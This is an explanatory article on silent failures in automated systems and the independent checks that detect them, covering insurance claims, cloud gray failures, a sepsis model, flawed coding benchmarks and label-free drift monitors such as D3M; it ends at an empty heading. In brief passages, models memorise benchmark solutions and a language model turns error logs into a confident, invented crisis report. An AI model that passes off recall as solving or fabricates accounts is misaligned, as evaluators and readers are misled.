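# Independent access to ground truth: how silent failures of automated systems are detected

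## What is a silent failure, and what would reveal it?

An automated system fails silently when its output is wrong but every signal its operators watch looks normal. Such failures occur in software that scores essays or sorts insurance claims, in cloud data centres, and in the equipment that airlines and nuclear plants depend on. To find one, somebody needs a way to get the right answer without relying on the faulty system. The methods vary by field but share a few ideas, and one invented example can introduce most of them.

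Suppose a health insurer uses a model to decide which of 100,000 claims a month to pay and which to reject. The clinics all use the same billing software, which sends claims to the database the model reads. A dashboard shows four figures: how many claims were processed, how long each one took, what share ended in a software error, and what share the model rejected. The rejection rate is normally about 12 per cent, and the dashboard turns red above 15. On 1 March, an update to the billing software replaces the date of treatment with the date of the invoice, which is usually a few weeks later. Every entry is still a valid date. But a patient who had treatment shortly before leaving the insurer now appears to have had it after the cover ended, and the model rejects the claim. Rejections rise from 12,000 a month to 13,500, or 13.5 per cent, so the dashboard stays green while 1,500 people a month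 lose money that the insurer owes them.

This is a *silent failure*. The *ground truth* for a claim is the correct answer, payable or not, established without relying on the model. The *source record* is the original material behind the model's input, here the scanned claim form and the invoice showing the treatment date. A *monitor* is any person, program or instrument whose task is to notice that another system has failed. Both the dashboard and the employee who looks at it each morning are monitors. The *detection delay* is the time between the start of the failure and its discovery. If a claims handler opens a file on 1 September after an appeal and spots the wrong date, the detection delay is six months, and the model has by then wrongly refused about 9,000 claims.

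Computer engineers have an older vocabulary for the same chain of events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from correct service. For the insurer, the fault is the changed field, the error is the wrong date in all 100,000 monthly records, and the failure is the 1,500 wrong refusals. Most of the errors never become failures, because a date that is a few weeks off makes no difference to someone whose cover continues. The paper uses "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers nothing at all, and calls a wrong answer without a warning an "unsignaled failure".

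### Healthy to the monitor, broken to the user

The insurer's dashboard measures whether the service is running, which it is. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Its simplest example involves the heartbeat, a short message that a program sends at intervals to show that it is running. If the part of the program that handles requests gets stuck while the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the error-handling software treats the system as healthy even though the customer gets no answer.

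Some of the Azure incidents followed this pattern. Virtual machines, which are rented computers that run as software on a shared physical machine, had severe network problems, for instance because of a driver bug. The failure detector received their heartbeats through a helper program on the same physical machine, over a local channel that bypassed the broken network, so no recovery began until a user reported the problem. In the incident that Huang and colleagues plot over time, the detector recorded the machine as down only at the times when the user rebooted it.

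"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" defines gray failure by *differential observability*, a difference between what a system's users and its own monitoring detect. In this model, a system contains an observer, which gathers information about the system's health, and a reactor, which makes repairs based on what the observer detects. The programs and people that use the system are its "apps". A gray failure exists when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. If both detect the problem, repair follows soon. If only the observer detects it, repair can start before any app is affected, unless the alarm is false. If only the app detects it, the problem causes harm because nothing prompts the reactor to make a repair.

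Gray failures in the cloud often become obvious eventually. In one Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that assigned work to it. The server kept taking on data, crashing and rebooting until a detector removed it from service. Its load then moved to the remaining servers, which failed in the same way. Machines that used the storage had logged a rise in errors well before the storage service detected a problem, so there was time to act. Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on first-hand experience and give no count. In *Gray Failure*, a later talk with more Azure cases, Li and Huang (2024) still treat differential observability as the key feature.

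The insurer's failure is harder to detect for two reasons. First, a wrong date does not fill up a disk, so the failure can continue without becoming obvious. Second, a customer whose network is down knows it, but many claimants will read a polite rejection letter and assume that the insurer is right. If every claimant did so, neither side would notice a problem, and the failure would not meet the 2017 definition of gray failure, which requires an app to detect it.

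*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a silent failure found in a test of software that passes requests from applications to language models. When two processes served the same conversation at once, each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the later write erased the turn added by the other process. Every request returned a success code, and response times and error rates did not change. The model's answers became a little less coherent, which a user could easily take for ordinary variation. The bug was discovered only because a separate benchmark was scoring the content of the conversations. Pandey and Singh, who work at the company Metriqual, conclude that the most severe failures in such software are silent. Their catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so this example is more informative than their general conclusion.

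### A definition in symbols

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, a preprint by an independent researcher, offers a definition that does not depend on a user noticing. Let *s* be the state of the system and let **M** = {*M*₁, …, *M*ₙ} be all the measurements that its operators have in place. Each measurement *M*ᵢ has a set of values *D*ᵢ that it takes when the system is working. Then

δ(*s*, **M**) = 1 if *M*ᵢ(*s*) lies outside *D*ᵢ for at least one *i*, and δ(*s*, **M**) = 0 otherwise.

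A failure is "evaluation-blind" when δ = 0, meaning that every deployed measurement stays within its normal range. Three of the insurer's four measurements have not changed. The fourth, the rejection rate, has risen from 12 to 13.5 per cent, but its normal range runs up to 15, so δ = 0. Had the insurer set the limit at 13 per cent, δ would be 1 and someone would have investigated in March. A tighter limit also causes more false alarms, when an ordinary change in the mix of claims pushes the rate up.

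The formula also shows why a dashboard with no alerts is weak evidence that a system is working. δ equals 0 both in a silent failure and in every month when all is well. Nothing inside **M** distinguishes the two, so the judgement that the system is failing has to come from outside **M**. Bajaj, who classed 19 of 36 public incidents as silent, concludes that the expected time to detection is infinite if the set of measurements stays fixed. In practice, such failures surface when someone adds a measurement, the harm becomes visible outside the system, or a person reviews the outputs directly.

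Adding a measurement helps only if the system's observable signals can show the failure. Bajaj writes **M\*** for every measurement that those signals would allow, including those that nobody has installed. Blindness is *incidental* if δ(*s*, **M**) = 0 but δ(*s*, **M\***) = 1, meaning that an available check would show the failure but nobody has installed it. It is *structural* if δ(*s*, **M\***) = 0, meaning that no use of the available signals would show the failure. If the insurer stores a scan of each invoice, its blindness is incidental, since a program could compare the treatment date on the scan with the date in the field. If the clinics send only the database entry and keep the paper, the blindness is structural, and the insurer would have to ask the clinics for new information because no analysis of its own data would reveal the fault.

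The line between structural and incidental blindness is less firm than the symbols suggest. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The code used an average over a whole sequence where the method called for a separate ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word). The usual training curves looked healthy, and a contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification. Yet Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to catch the bug, and a training run has the data to calculate them, which would make the blindness incidental. The answer depends on what counts as an available signal and on whether anyone would have thought to look. Huang and colleagues draw a related line between gray failures that come from a poor observer, which better design would fix, and those that no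 single component can detect because each has only a partial view. Pooling observations from many components can expose the second kind, so it is not structural in Bajaj's sense.

### What a second source of information has to be like

The usual remedy for an unreliable source is to add another. The 2015 entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *redundancy* as "provision of more than one means for performing a function". Two alarm clocks on a bedside table, for example, are redundant in this sense.

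Two things have *independence* if a fault in one does not make a fault in the other more likely. A bedroom clock and a friend who has promised to telephone are independent, or nearly so. Electropedia's nuclear-field entry for *redundancy* (2014) includes part of this idea in its definition, which requires that any one element can do the job whatever the state of the others.

If both clocks plug into the same socket, a power cut at night stops both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause makes several items fail that one would otherwise think independent. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) notes that the potential for such failures makes redundancy less effective.

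The standard defence is *diversity*, which Electropedia's entry on *diverse redundancy* (2015) describes as using different designs or resources for the redundant functions. Replacing one of the mains clocks with a wind-up clock would be an example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists working principles, operating conditions, design teams and manufacturers as things that can differ. Its example is a protection system that acts on both a pressure limit and a temperature limit.

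Adding equipment does not help by itself, and it can make subtle faults more harmful. Data centres connect their servers through several parallel core switches, and if one stops, traffic goes around it. But if a switch drops only some packets at random, the routing software usually keeps using it. Huang and colleagues consider a request that goes out to *m* servers and must wait for nearly all of them to reply. With *n* core switches, the chance that the request crosses a given switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 4 switches and 20 servers, this is 99.7 per cent, so one bad switch delays almost every request, and adding switches makes it more likely that at least one is bad.

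*Fail-safe* design instead makes a fault lead to a safe state. The safety valve on many gas heaters stays open only while a sensor in the pilot flame holds it open, so it shuts if the flame goes out or the sensor breaks. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to railway signals of the late nineteenth century, which showed "stop" if a wire broke. The idea is of limited use to the insurer, because the changed date field didn't break anything that could trigger a safe state. It is also not obvious what the safe state would be, since refusing everyone and paying everyone both do damage. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015) notes that the safe conditions need defining for each application. Sending doubtful claims to a human might work here, but only if something marks them as doubtful.

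Suppose a manager at the insurer distrusts the dashboard and buys another from a different vendor. The new dashboard reads the same database, finds the same valid dates and the same 13.5 per cent, and stays green. The two dashboards are redundant, and even diverse in design, but they are not independent with respect to this fault, because whenever the date field makes one wrong, it makes the other wrong too. Their agreement may do some harm because it looks like confirmation. A second model from another supplier would also reject the same claims for the same reason if it took its dates from the same field.

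A handler could detect the failure by taking 50 of the month's rejected claims at random and reading the scanned invoices. One rejection in nine is now wrong (1,500 of 13,500), so she should find five or six with a treatment date clearly within the period of cover. She doesn't need a theory about what went wrong. She can catch the errors because the scan reached her without passing through the field that the update changed, which matters more than her being human. If her screen showed only the database entry, she would approve the rejections too.

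The British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, in use from 1999, shows the harm that can result from a lack of independent access to ground truth. It produced false discrepancies in the accounts of local branches, and more than 700 of the people who ran them were wrongfully prosecuted. The accounts were audited, but in Bajaj's reading, the audits failed because they treated the system's own output as ground truth.

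### When the right answer is itself uncertain

An invoice shows when treatment took place but may not show whether it was medically necessary, and two experienced assessors with the same file can disagree about that. Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify. They also point out that a service can meet its written specification and still fail its users. The insurer's model failed in this way while following its instructions to reject any claim dated after the end of cover.

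Mistakes by the people who supply the ground truth make the measurement less accurate, but it can still reveal a failure. Suppose the insurer's readers misjudge 3 claims in 100, in either direction, and all the rejections before March were sound. A check of 100 rejections would then turn up about 3 apparent errors in February and about 13 in March, an increase that is hard to miss. If the update had caused only 1 wrong rejection in every 100, the expected count would have risen from 3 to about 4, which nobody could have distinguished from chance.

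An insurer or lender sometimes learns late, or never, whether an automated decision was right. A court case over a disputed claim may end years after the model rejected the claim, by which time the insurer has probably replaced the model. A lender who turns down an applicant does not learn whether that person would have repaid, and a claimant who accepts a wrong refusal leaves no appeal, complaint or correction in the file. The records an insurer receives without looking for them therefore come mostly from people who objected. To learn about the rest, the insurer has to pay someone to read claims that nobody has complained about.

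## How do automated scoring models get worse without an alarm, and who notices?

A scoring model is a program that assigns a case a number or a category, such as a grade for an essay, a risk for a loan applicant, or "pay" or "reject" for an insurance claim. Its developers usually test it before launch on cases whose correct answers they know. It may then run for years while the people it scores and the rules it should follow change.

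*Drift* is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes several kinds. *Data drift* is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of inputs *x* among the cases that reach the model. *Concept drift* is a change in P(*y* | *x*), the distribution of correct answers *y* for a given set of inputs.

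The insurer from the earlier example could suffer either data drift or concept drift. Suppose its model is wrong on 1 per cent of claims from people under 65 and 4 per cent of claims from older people. If the insurer takes over a rival with many elderly customers and the older group's share of claims rises from 20 to 50 per cent, this data drift raises the overall error rate from 1.6 to 2.5 per cent, although the model is no worse on any individual claim. Concept drift would occur if a new contract covered physiotherapy from 1 July but the model kept rejecting physiotherapy claims. If these made up 2,000 of the 12,000 claims rejected each month, those 2,000 rejections would now be wrong. The rejection rate would stay at exactly 12 per cent, so even a very tight limit on the dashboard would not trigger an alarm.

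The review also lists *label drift*, or prior probability shift, which it describes as a shift in the model's predictions. In statistics, prior probability shift usually means a change in P(*y*), the share of cases for which each answer is correct. The insurer can count its model's rejections every day, but someone has to read the files to learn how many claims deserved rejection. Engineers who lack correct answers often monitor inputs and predictions instead, but neither would change in the physiotherapy example.

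### Broken fields and replaced models

A fault in the data can look like drift even though nothing outside the computer has changed. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, many using language models, and sends the results to its owner by WhatsApp and Discord. One job asked a language model for a list in a fixed layout, and the program that read the reply identified each field by its line position. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up by one place, and the message showed a string meant to separate entries as the title. Wu's remedy was to identify fields by name.

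A change of units may be harder for a reader to notice than a misplaced separator, which at least looks odd. If a hospital's software starts recording body weight in pounds, a 60-kilogram patient appears in the database as 132, which is a believable weight in kilograms. A check for impossible values would not catch the error, and a model that uses weight to estimate risk or calculate a dose would treat the patient as more than twice as heavy as they are.

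Sometimes the model changes while the data stay the same. Many organisations use a supplier's language model over the internet, so the supplier can replace it without touching their code. Bajaj gives an example from March 2023, when developers using OpenAI's GPT-4 noticed that it followed instructions differently and wrote code in another style, though OpenAI had announced no update. In this account, reports on developer forums revealed the change after about 168 hours, and no monitoring alert had gone off. Bajaj cites no source, and GPT-4 had only come out that month, so the timing is doubtful. But it is plausible that no alert went off, since a change in style causes no errors or delays.

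### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 past hospitalisations, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The study covered 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019 (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021).

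The Epic Sepsis Model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 per cent chance of getting a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported a substantially higher value. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of about 33 per cent, and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

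When the model misses a patient, no error message appears. The model gives that patient a low score, as it would someone who is well, and a nurse looking at the screen cannot tell the two apart. The study covers a single period, so it is unclear whether the model had declined or had always been this weak. Other tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

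In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the alert threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the rate for the old version. Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

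The accuracy figures leave out some of the patients who most needed a warning. The new version's scores in the first hour of care vary so much without a complete blood count that Epic recommends discarding them. The study therefore excluded the 30 per cent of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan that met the definition within that hour and had no blood count.

A hospital whose patients change over the years is in much the same position as one that adopts a model from elsewhere, so the differences between the four hospital systems are informative. A threshold of 14 caught 60 per cent of cases at Michigan, while at Emory, in Georgia, the threshold that caught the same share was 37. Each system had tuned the model separately, so the scales are not identical. Still, a manager at Michigan who copied Emory's threshold would have missed more than 40 per cent of cases and seen only a welcome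 fall in alerts.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of patients matters within one health system. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 overall, 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department, and 0.75 for those admitted from it to the hospital. More than two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home, and these patients are comparatively easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. If most of them went to a new walk-in clinic instead, the overall AUC would probably fall, even though the model scored every remaining patient exactly as before. Dutta and colleagues also calculated the AUC weekly and found no drift, but they had less than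 six months of data.

### When the correct answer changes

Part of the dispute over the first version was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical signs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

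Dutta and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice by checking the same scores against three definitions in common use.

| Definition | Main use | Cases among 198,494 visits | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

If a hospital changed its official definition of sepsis from Sepsis-3 to Adult Sepsis Event, it would count a third fewer cases and the model's measured accuracy would drop, even with the same patients and scores. A change to SEP-1 would make the model appear to improve, which could hide a real decline. The choice of measure also matters, because the model's AUC was highest under SEP-1, but its alerts were most often right under Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train it.

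### Answers that come late or never

A *label* is the ground truth attached to one case. Even with a settled definition, labels can take a long time to arrive. A borrower with a three-year loan may stop paying in the thirtieth month, so a lender cannot fully judge this year's decisions until three years from now. If an input field breaks today, the losses may not show up in the repayment figures until long after somebody could have fixed the field.

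Other labels never arrive because the model's decision prevents them. Suppose a lender approves 7,000 applicants a month, of whom 210, or 3 per cent, later default. A faulty income field then makes the model reject 1,000 people it would otherwise have approved, who are no riskier than the other 6,000. Defaults fall to 180, still 3 per cent of approvals. The default rate, the lender's only direct measure of accuracy, has not changed, but the model has rejected 970 people who would have repaid. The lender can see that approvals have dropped, but this could just as well mean that weaker applicants applied that month. To find out, the lender would have to lend to some of the people the model rejects.

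Hospitals have a similar gap. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as a sepsis case only if a clinician had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. If both the model and the clinicians missed a patient with sepsis, the study counted the patient as not having sepsis and the model's low score as correct. The model's true sensitivity may therefore be lower than the reported figure. Alerts can also prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

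### When the test is wrong

In software engineering, a program can label a solution as correct or incorrect by running tests on it, but these labels may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, is a benchmark that compares models on a fixed set of 500 tasks, taken from real problem reports in open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes a set of hidden tests. The original programmers wrote many of these tests to check their own repair, so the tests may reject a different repair that also works.

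OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6 per cent of the total, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the audited tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49, the tests required details that the task description did not. One task was to make a program that draws diagrams read Python's type hints, but a solution could pass only if it contained a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one of these, the original repair fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one. The remaining seven had miscellaneous problems.

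The auditors chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so they were not a random sample. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applies the 59.4 per cent figure to the whole benchmark. The audit supports a minimum of 82 flawed tasks out of 500, or 16.4 per cent, and the 362 unaudited tasks may contain more.

A second problem, memorization, raised scores. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, so they had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it from the project's release history in its written reasoning. Because the flawed tests lowered scores and memorization raised them, the published percentage could look reasonable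 despite both problems.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for retiring the benchmark, because memorised answers can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI gave named examples from public code, which anyone can check. The audit also found flaws that OpenAI's own review had missed in 2024, when three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks before OpenAI selected these 500.

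OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The share of its 731 public tasks that the best models could solve rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of this benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. A review by software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

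Some of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro were too lenient and accepted incomplete repairs. This was the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 per cent according to the agent review. If about 30 per cent of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 per cent must have passed some of the broken ones. Someone who reviewed only the model's failures would not find those tasks.

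### Who finds the failures

In 19 of 36 public incidents that Bajaj collected, or 53 per cent, no alert went off, and the failure came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. All four infrastructure failures, such as server outages, triggered an alert. None of the five evaluation failures did, but Bajaj defines that class as failures in which the measuring system itself is at fault, which partly explains the result.

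The 53 per cent is a weak guide to other systems. Bajaj, the sole author, decided which incidents were silent. A second person classified 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed every time, but did not judge whether they were silent. The cases come from court documents, regulators, academic papers, company reports and the press, which tend to cover serious failures that somebody eventually found. The paper also makes an arithmetical slip in its proposed "failure budget" for each use of a model. In its example, a lending system with 100,000 requests has one failure of weight 3 and one of weight 2. By Bajaj's formula that is 0.05 weighted failures per 1,000 requests, or 5 per cent of the permitted rate of 1 per 1,000, but the table gives 50 per cent and a warning. The slip does not affect the count of silent incidents, which agrees with the paper's breakdown by type.

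Wu's study follows a single system, a personal assistant with 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks, and documents 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. A person discovered about 70 per cent of the silent failures by reading what the system had sent and noticing, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output and does no programming during that time.

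The 70 per cent figure needs to be read with care. Wu included an incident only if every automatic indicator had stayed normal for a time. This largely excludes incidents that the tests would have discovered, and Wu accepts that the comparison is partly circular. The table that gives the figure labels its shares "qualitative" and describes other means of discovery only as "high" or "rising". Wu and Claude, Anthropic's language model, built the system and investigated and classified the incidents. Claude also drafted the paper. An owner reading messages from a system he or she designed is also likely to be more attentive than most users.

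Reading the output is not always enough either. In one incident, error messages got into the notes that a language model was summarising, and the model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The crisis had not happened, but a reader could only have known this by checking elsewhere. Wu has since had another language model criticise the previous day's output. It has found real faults, including a fabrication, but it has also had bugs and once wrongly reported that a text had been cut short.

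The checks could also fail silently. For months, 67 of them ran an empty piece of code and always reported success. Wu discovered this only by deliberately breaking the system to test a new check, which still passed. The longest silent failure lasted 60 days and affected backups to an external drive. The operating system was blocking both the backup and the diagnostic tools, so the tools returned nothing, and the system recorded their empty reports as normal.

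Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place at the time could have caught them. The checks could not have fully caught any of the 15, and would have given a partial warning for only two. Twelve involved kinds of problems that the checks did not cover because nobody had thought of them. With the checks Wu added afterwards, the system should at least partly catch a repeat of 13 of the 15.

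## How much can be detected without knowing the right answers?

An operator without labels still has every input the model receives and every output it produces. Most checks on this data compare new inputs with old ones, estimate accuracy from the model's confidence, or measure how much several models disagree. These checks need few resources and can catch real failures. But each depends on an assumption about how the correct answers relate to the inputs, and the operator cannot confirm that assumption from unlabelled data.

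### Comparing new inputs with old ones

The insurer could keep last year's claims as a reference and compare each week's claims with them. A program calculates a single number for the difference between the two sets and raises an alarm if it passes a threshold. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that early drift detectors instead tracked the model's errors, which requires labels to arrive promptly.

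One flexible version is the classifier two-sample test. The insurer mixes equal numbers of old and new claims, trains a second model to guess which ones are new, and tests it on further claims. If nothing has changed, the guesses are right about half the time. After the billing update of 1 March, they would probably have been right more often, because the recorded treatment dates had suddenly moved closer to the claims' arrival dates. This test could have found the fault that the dashboard missed.

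The same test would also go off if the insurer signed up a large employer with young staff, or if flu claims rose in winter, although the model might handle these claims well. Measures of this kind correlate only weakly with actual losses in performance, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) suggests how many changes are harmless. The researchers, from the bank J.P. Morgan, trained models on data after removing part of the population, such as 80 per cent of the cases above the median for one feature. They then gradually put these cases back. Using four datasets, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health, they generated 7,273 shifts, counting repeats. A test that used the true answers found a rise in the average error in only 1,218 (17 per cent). The share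 of cases with a large error rose in 2,971 (41 per cent). An operator who investigated every shift would have wasted most of the effort, even though the researchers had aimed the shifts at the models' weak points. However, the test can miss small increases, and the proportions in an ordinary business could be quite different.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many models attach a confidence to each answer, such as 0.9 for "pay". If answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right 90 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level, the average confidence would equal the accuracy. Engineers can adjust a model so that this roughly holds for familiar data, but it often stops holding when the data change.

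Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple alternative, *average thresholded confidence*. Suppose the insurer has 10,000 old claims with labels, and the model was wrong on 500 of them. The insurer looks for the confidence level *t* below which exactly 500 of these claims fall, say 0.62. If 9,000 of the next 100,000 claims fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 9 per cent. The method does not assume that those 9,000 claims are the wrong ones, only that the two numbers keep matching. In symbols, with *s*(*x*) for the confidence score, the insurer chooses *t* so that

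P_old(*s*(*x*) < *t*) = error rate on the old data,

and then estimates the new error rate as P_new(*s*(*x*) < *t*).

On newly collected photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, the better of two versions of this method estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. Using the model's average confidence as the estimate gave an error of 6.0 points, even after adjustment. The method did much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar members, as when a model that learned "dog" from spaniels is tested on greyhounds. On one such test, which used categories of non-living things, the average error was 18.3 points, so an estimate of 90 per cent could mean a true accuracy of 72.

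More recent methods try to rely less on the model's own output. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's biases grow when the data change, which makes any performance estimate based on its output alone unreliable. They use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and adjust its predictions to resemble those of the model under test. They then blend the two sets of predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measure how often the tested model agrees with the blend. This improved on earlier methods across a range of datasets. But a foundation model would have no information about a change in this insurer's contracts, and both models can make the same mistake.

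*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) estimates a detector's error rate by comparing its output with the mix of correct answers in the training data. Most of the estimates were within 0.1, or 10 percentage points, of the true rate, and they remained more reliable than estimates based on average confidence as the detector's output drifted. An error of 10 points is still large for a detector that is normally wrong 5 per cent of the time.

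### D3M

Several models can fit the same old data equally well and still give different answers on new data. When they agree on a new case, the old data probably determined the answer, but when they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and it may be the one in use. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a three-stage monitor called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M).

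In the training stage, engineers build a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores for each case, instead of the fixed scores an ordinary network produces. The average over this distribution gives the model's normal answer, ȳ. Random draws from it give alternative answers, ŷ, which stand in for the answers of other models that fit the old data.

In the calibration stage, the engineers take a batch of *m* old cases that the network did not train on. They draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers, count how often each set differs from the normal answers, and keep the highest rate:

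φ = max over *k* of (1/*m*) × (number of cases *i* where ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ).

They repeat this for 1,000 batches, and the resulting values of φ show how much disagreement to expect when nothing has changed. This stage needs no labels.

During deployment, the monitor calculates φ for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if φ falls in the top share α of the stored values. Suppose α is 0.10 and 900 of the 1,000 stored values lie below 0.16. If one set of alternative answers differs from the normal answers on 40 of the 200 cases in a batch, φ is 0.20 and the monitor raises an alarm.

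#### What counts as deterioration

Let *f* be the model in use, *P* the old inputs and *Q* the new ones. Let *g* be the rule that gave the correct answers for the old data and *g*′ the rule for the new data. Write err_*Q*(*f*, *g*′) for the share of cases from *Q* on which *f* and *g*′ differ. The model has deteriorated if

err_*Q*(*f*, *g*′) > err_*P*(*f*, *g*).

Nobody can calculate the left side without labels, so Nguyen and colleagues use a substitute. They call a shift deteriorating if there is another model *h* such that *f* and *h* both have an error of at most ε on the old data, and

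err_*Q*(*h*, *f*) > err_*P*(*h*, *f*).

Some model that also performed well on the old data disagrees with *f* more often on the new data than on the old.

The link between the two definitions depends on the correct answers still following the same rule, so that *g* = *g*′. If they do, and *g* is among the models under consideration, a real deterioration always meets the substitute definition, because *g* can serve as *h*. The reverse does not follow, because *h* may be the model that is wrong. The paper offers a proof of the reverse for cases where no event's probability differs by more than κ between *P* and *Q*, and where disagreement between *f* and *h* rises by at least 2(κ + ε). But these conditions contradict each other, because disagreement between *f* and *h* is itself an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ. An alarm from D3M is therefore a reason to check the model,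 but does not prove that it has got worse.

#### The guarantees

The paper's guarantees apply to tasks with two possible answers and to an idealised D3M that searches every model with a low error on the old data. If no such model disagrees with *f* more on the new data than on the old, the probability of a false alarm is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. This bound does not cover a harmless shift on which another of these models makes more errors.

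When a deteriorating shift occurs, the monitor detects it with high probability if the batch is large enough. The required size is roughly proportional to 1/(ξ − 2ε)², where ξ is the largest rise in disagreement and ε is the model's original error. If the original error is 5 per cent, detecting a rise of 30 percentage points takes about a quarter as many cases as detecting a rise of 20.

The guarantee also requires the highest disagreement on the new data to exceed the highest on the old data. This condition can fail if the model is poorly trained. If some alternatives already disagree with it a great deal on old cases, a new disagreement elsewhere may not raise the maximum. The detection rate then falls to about the false alarm rate, however many cases the operator collects. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a more accurate model at the start.

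#### Results

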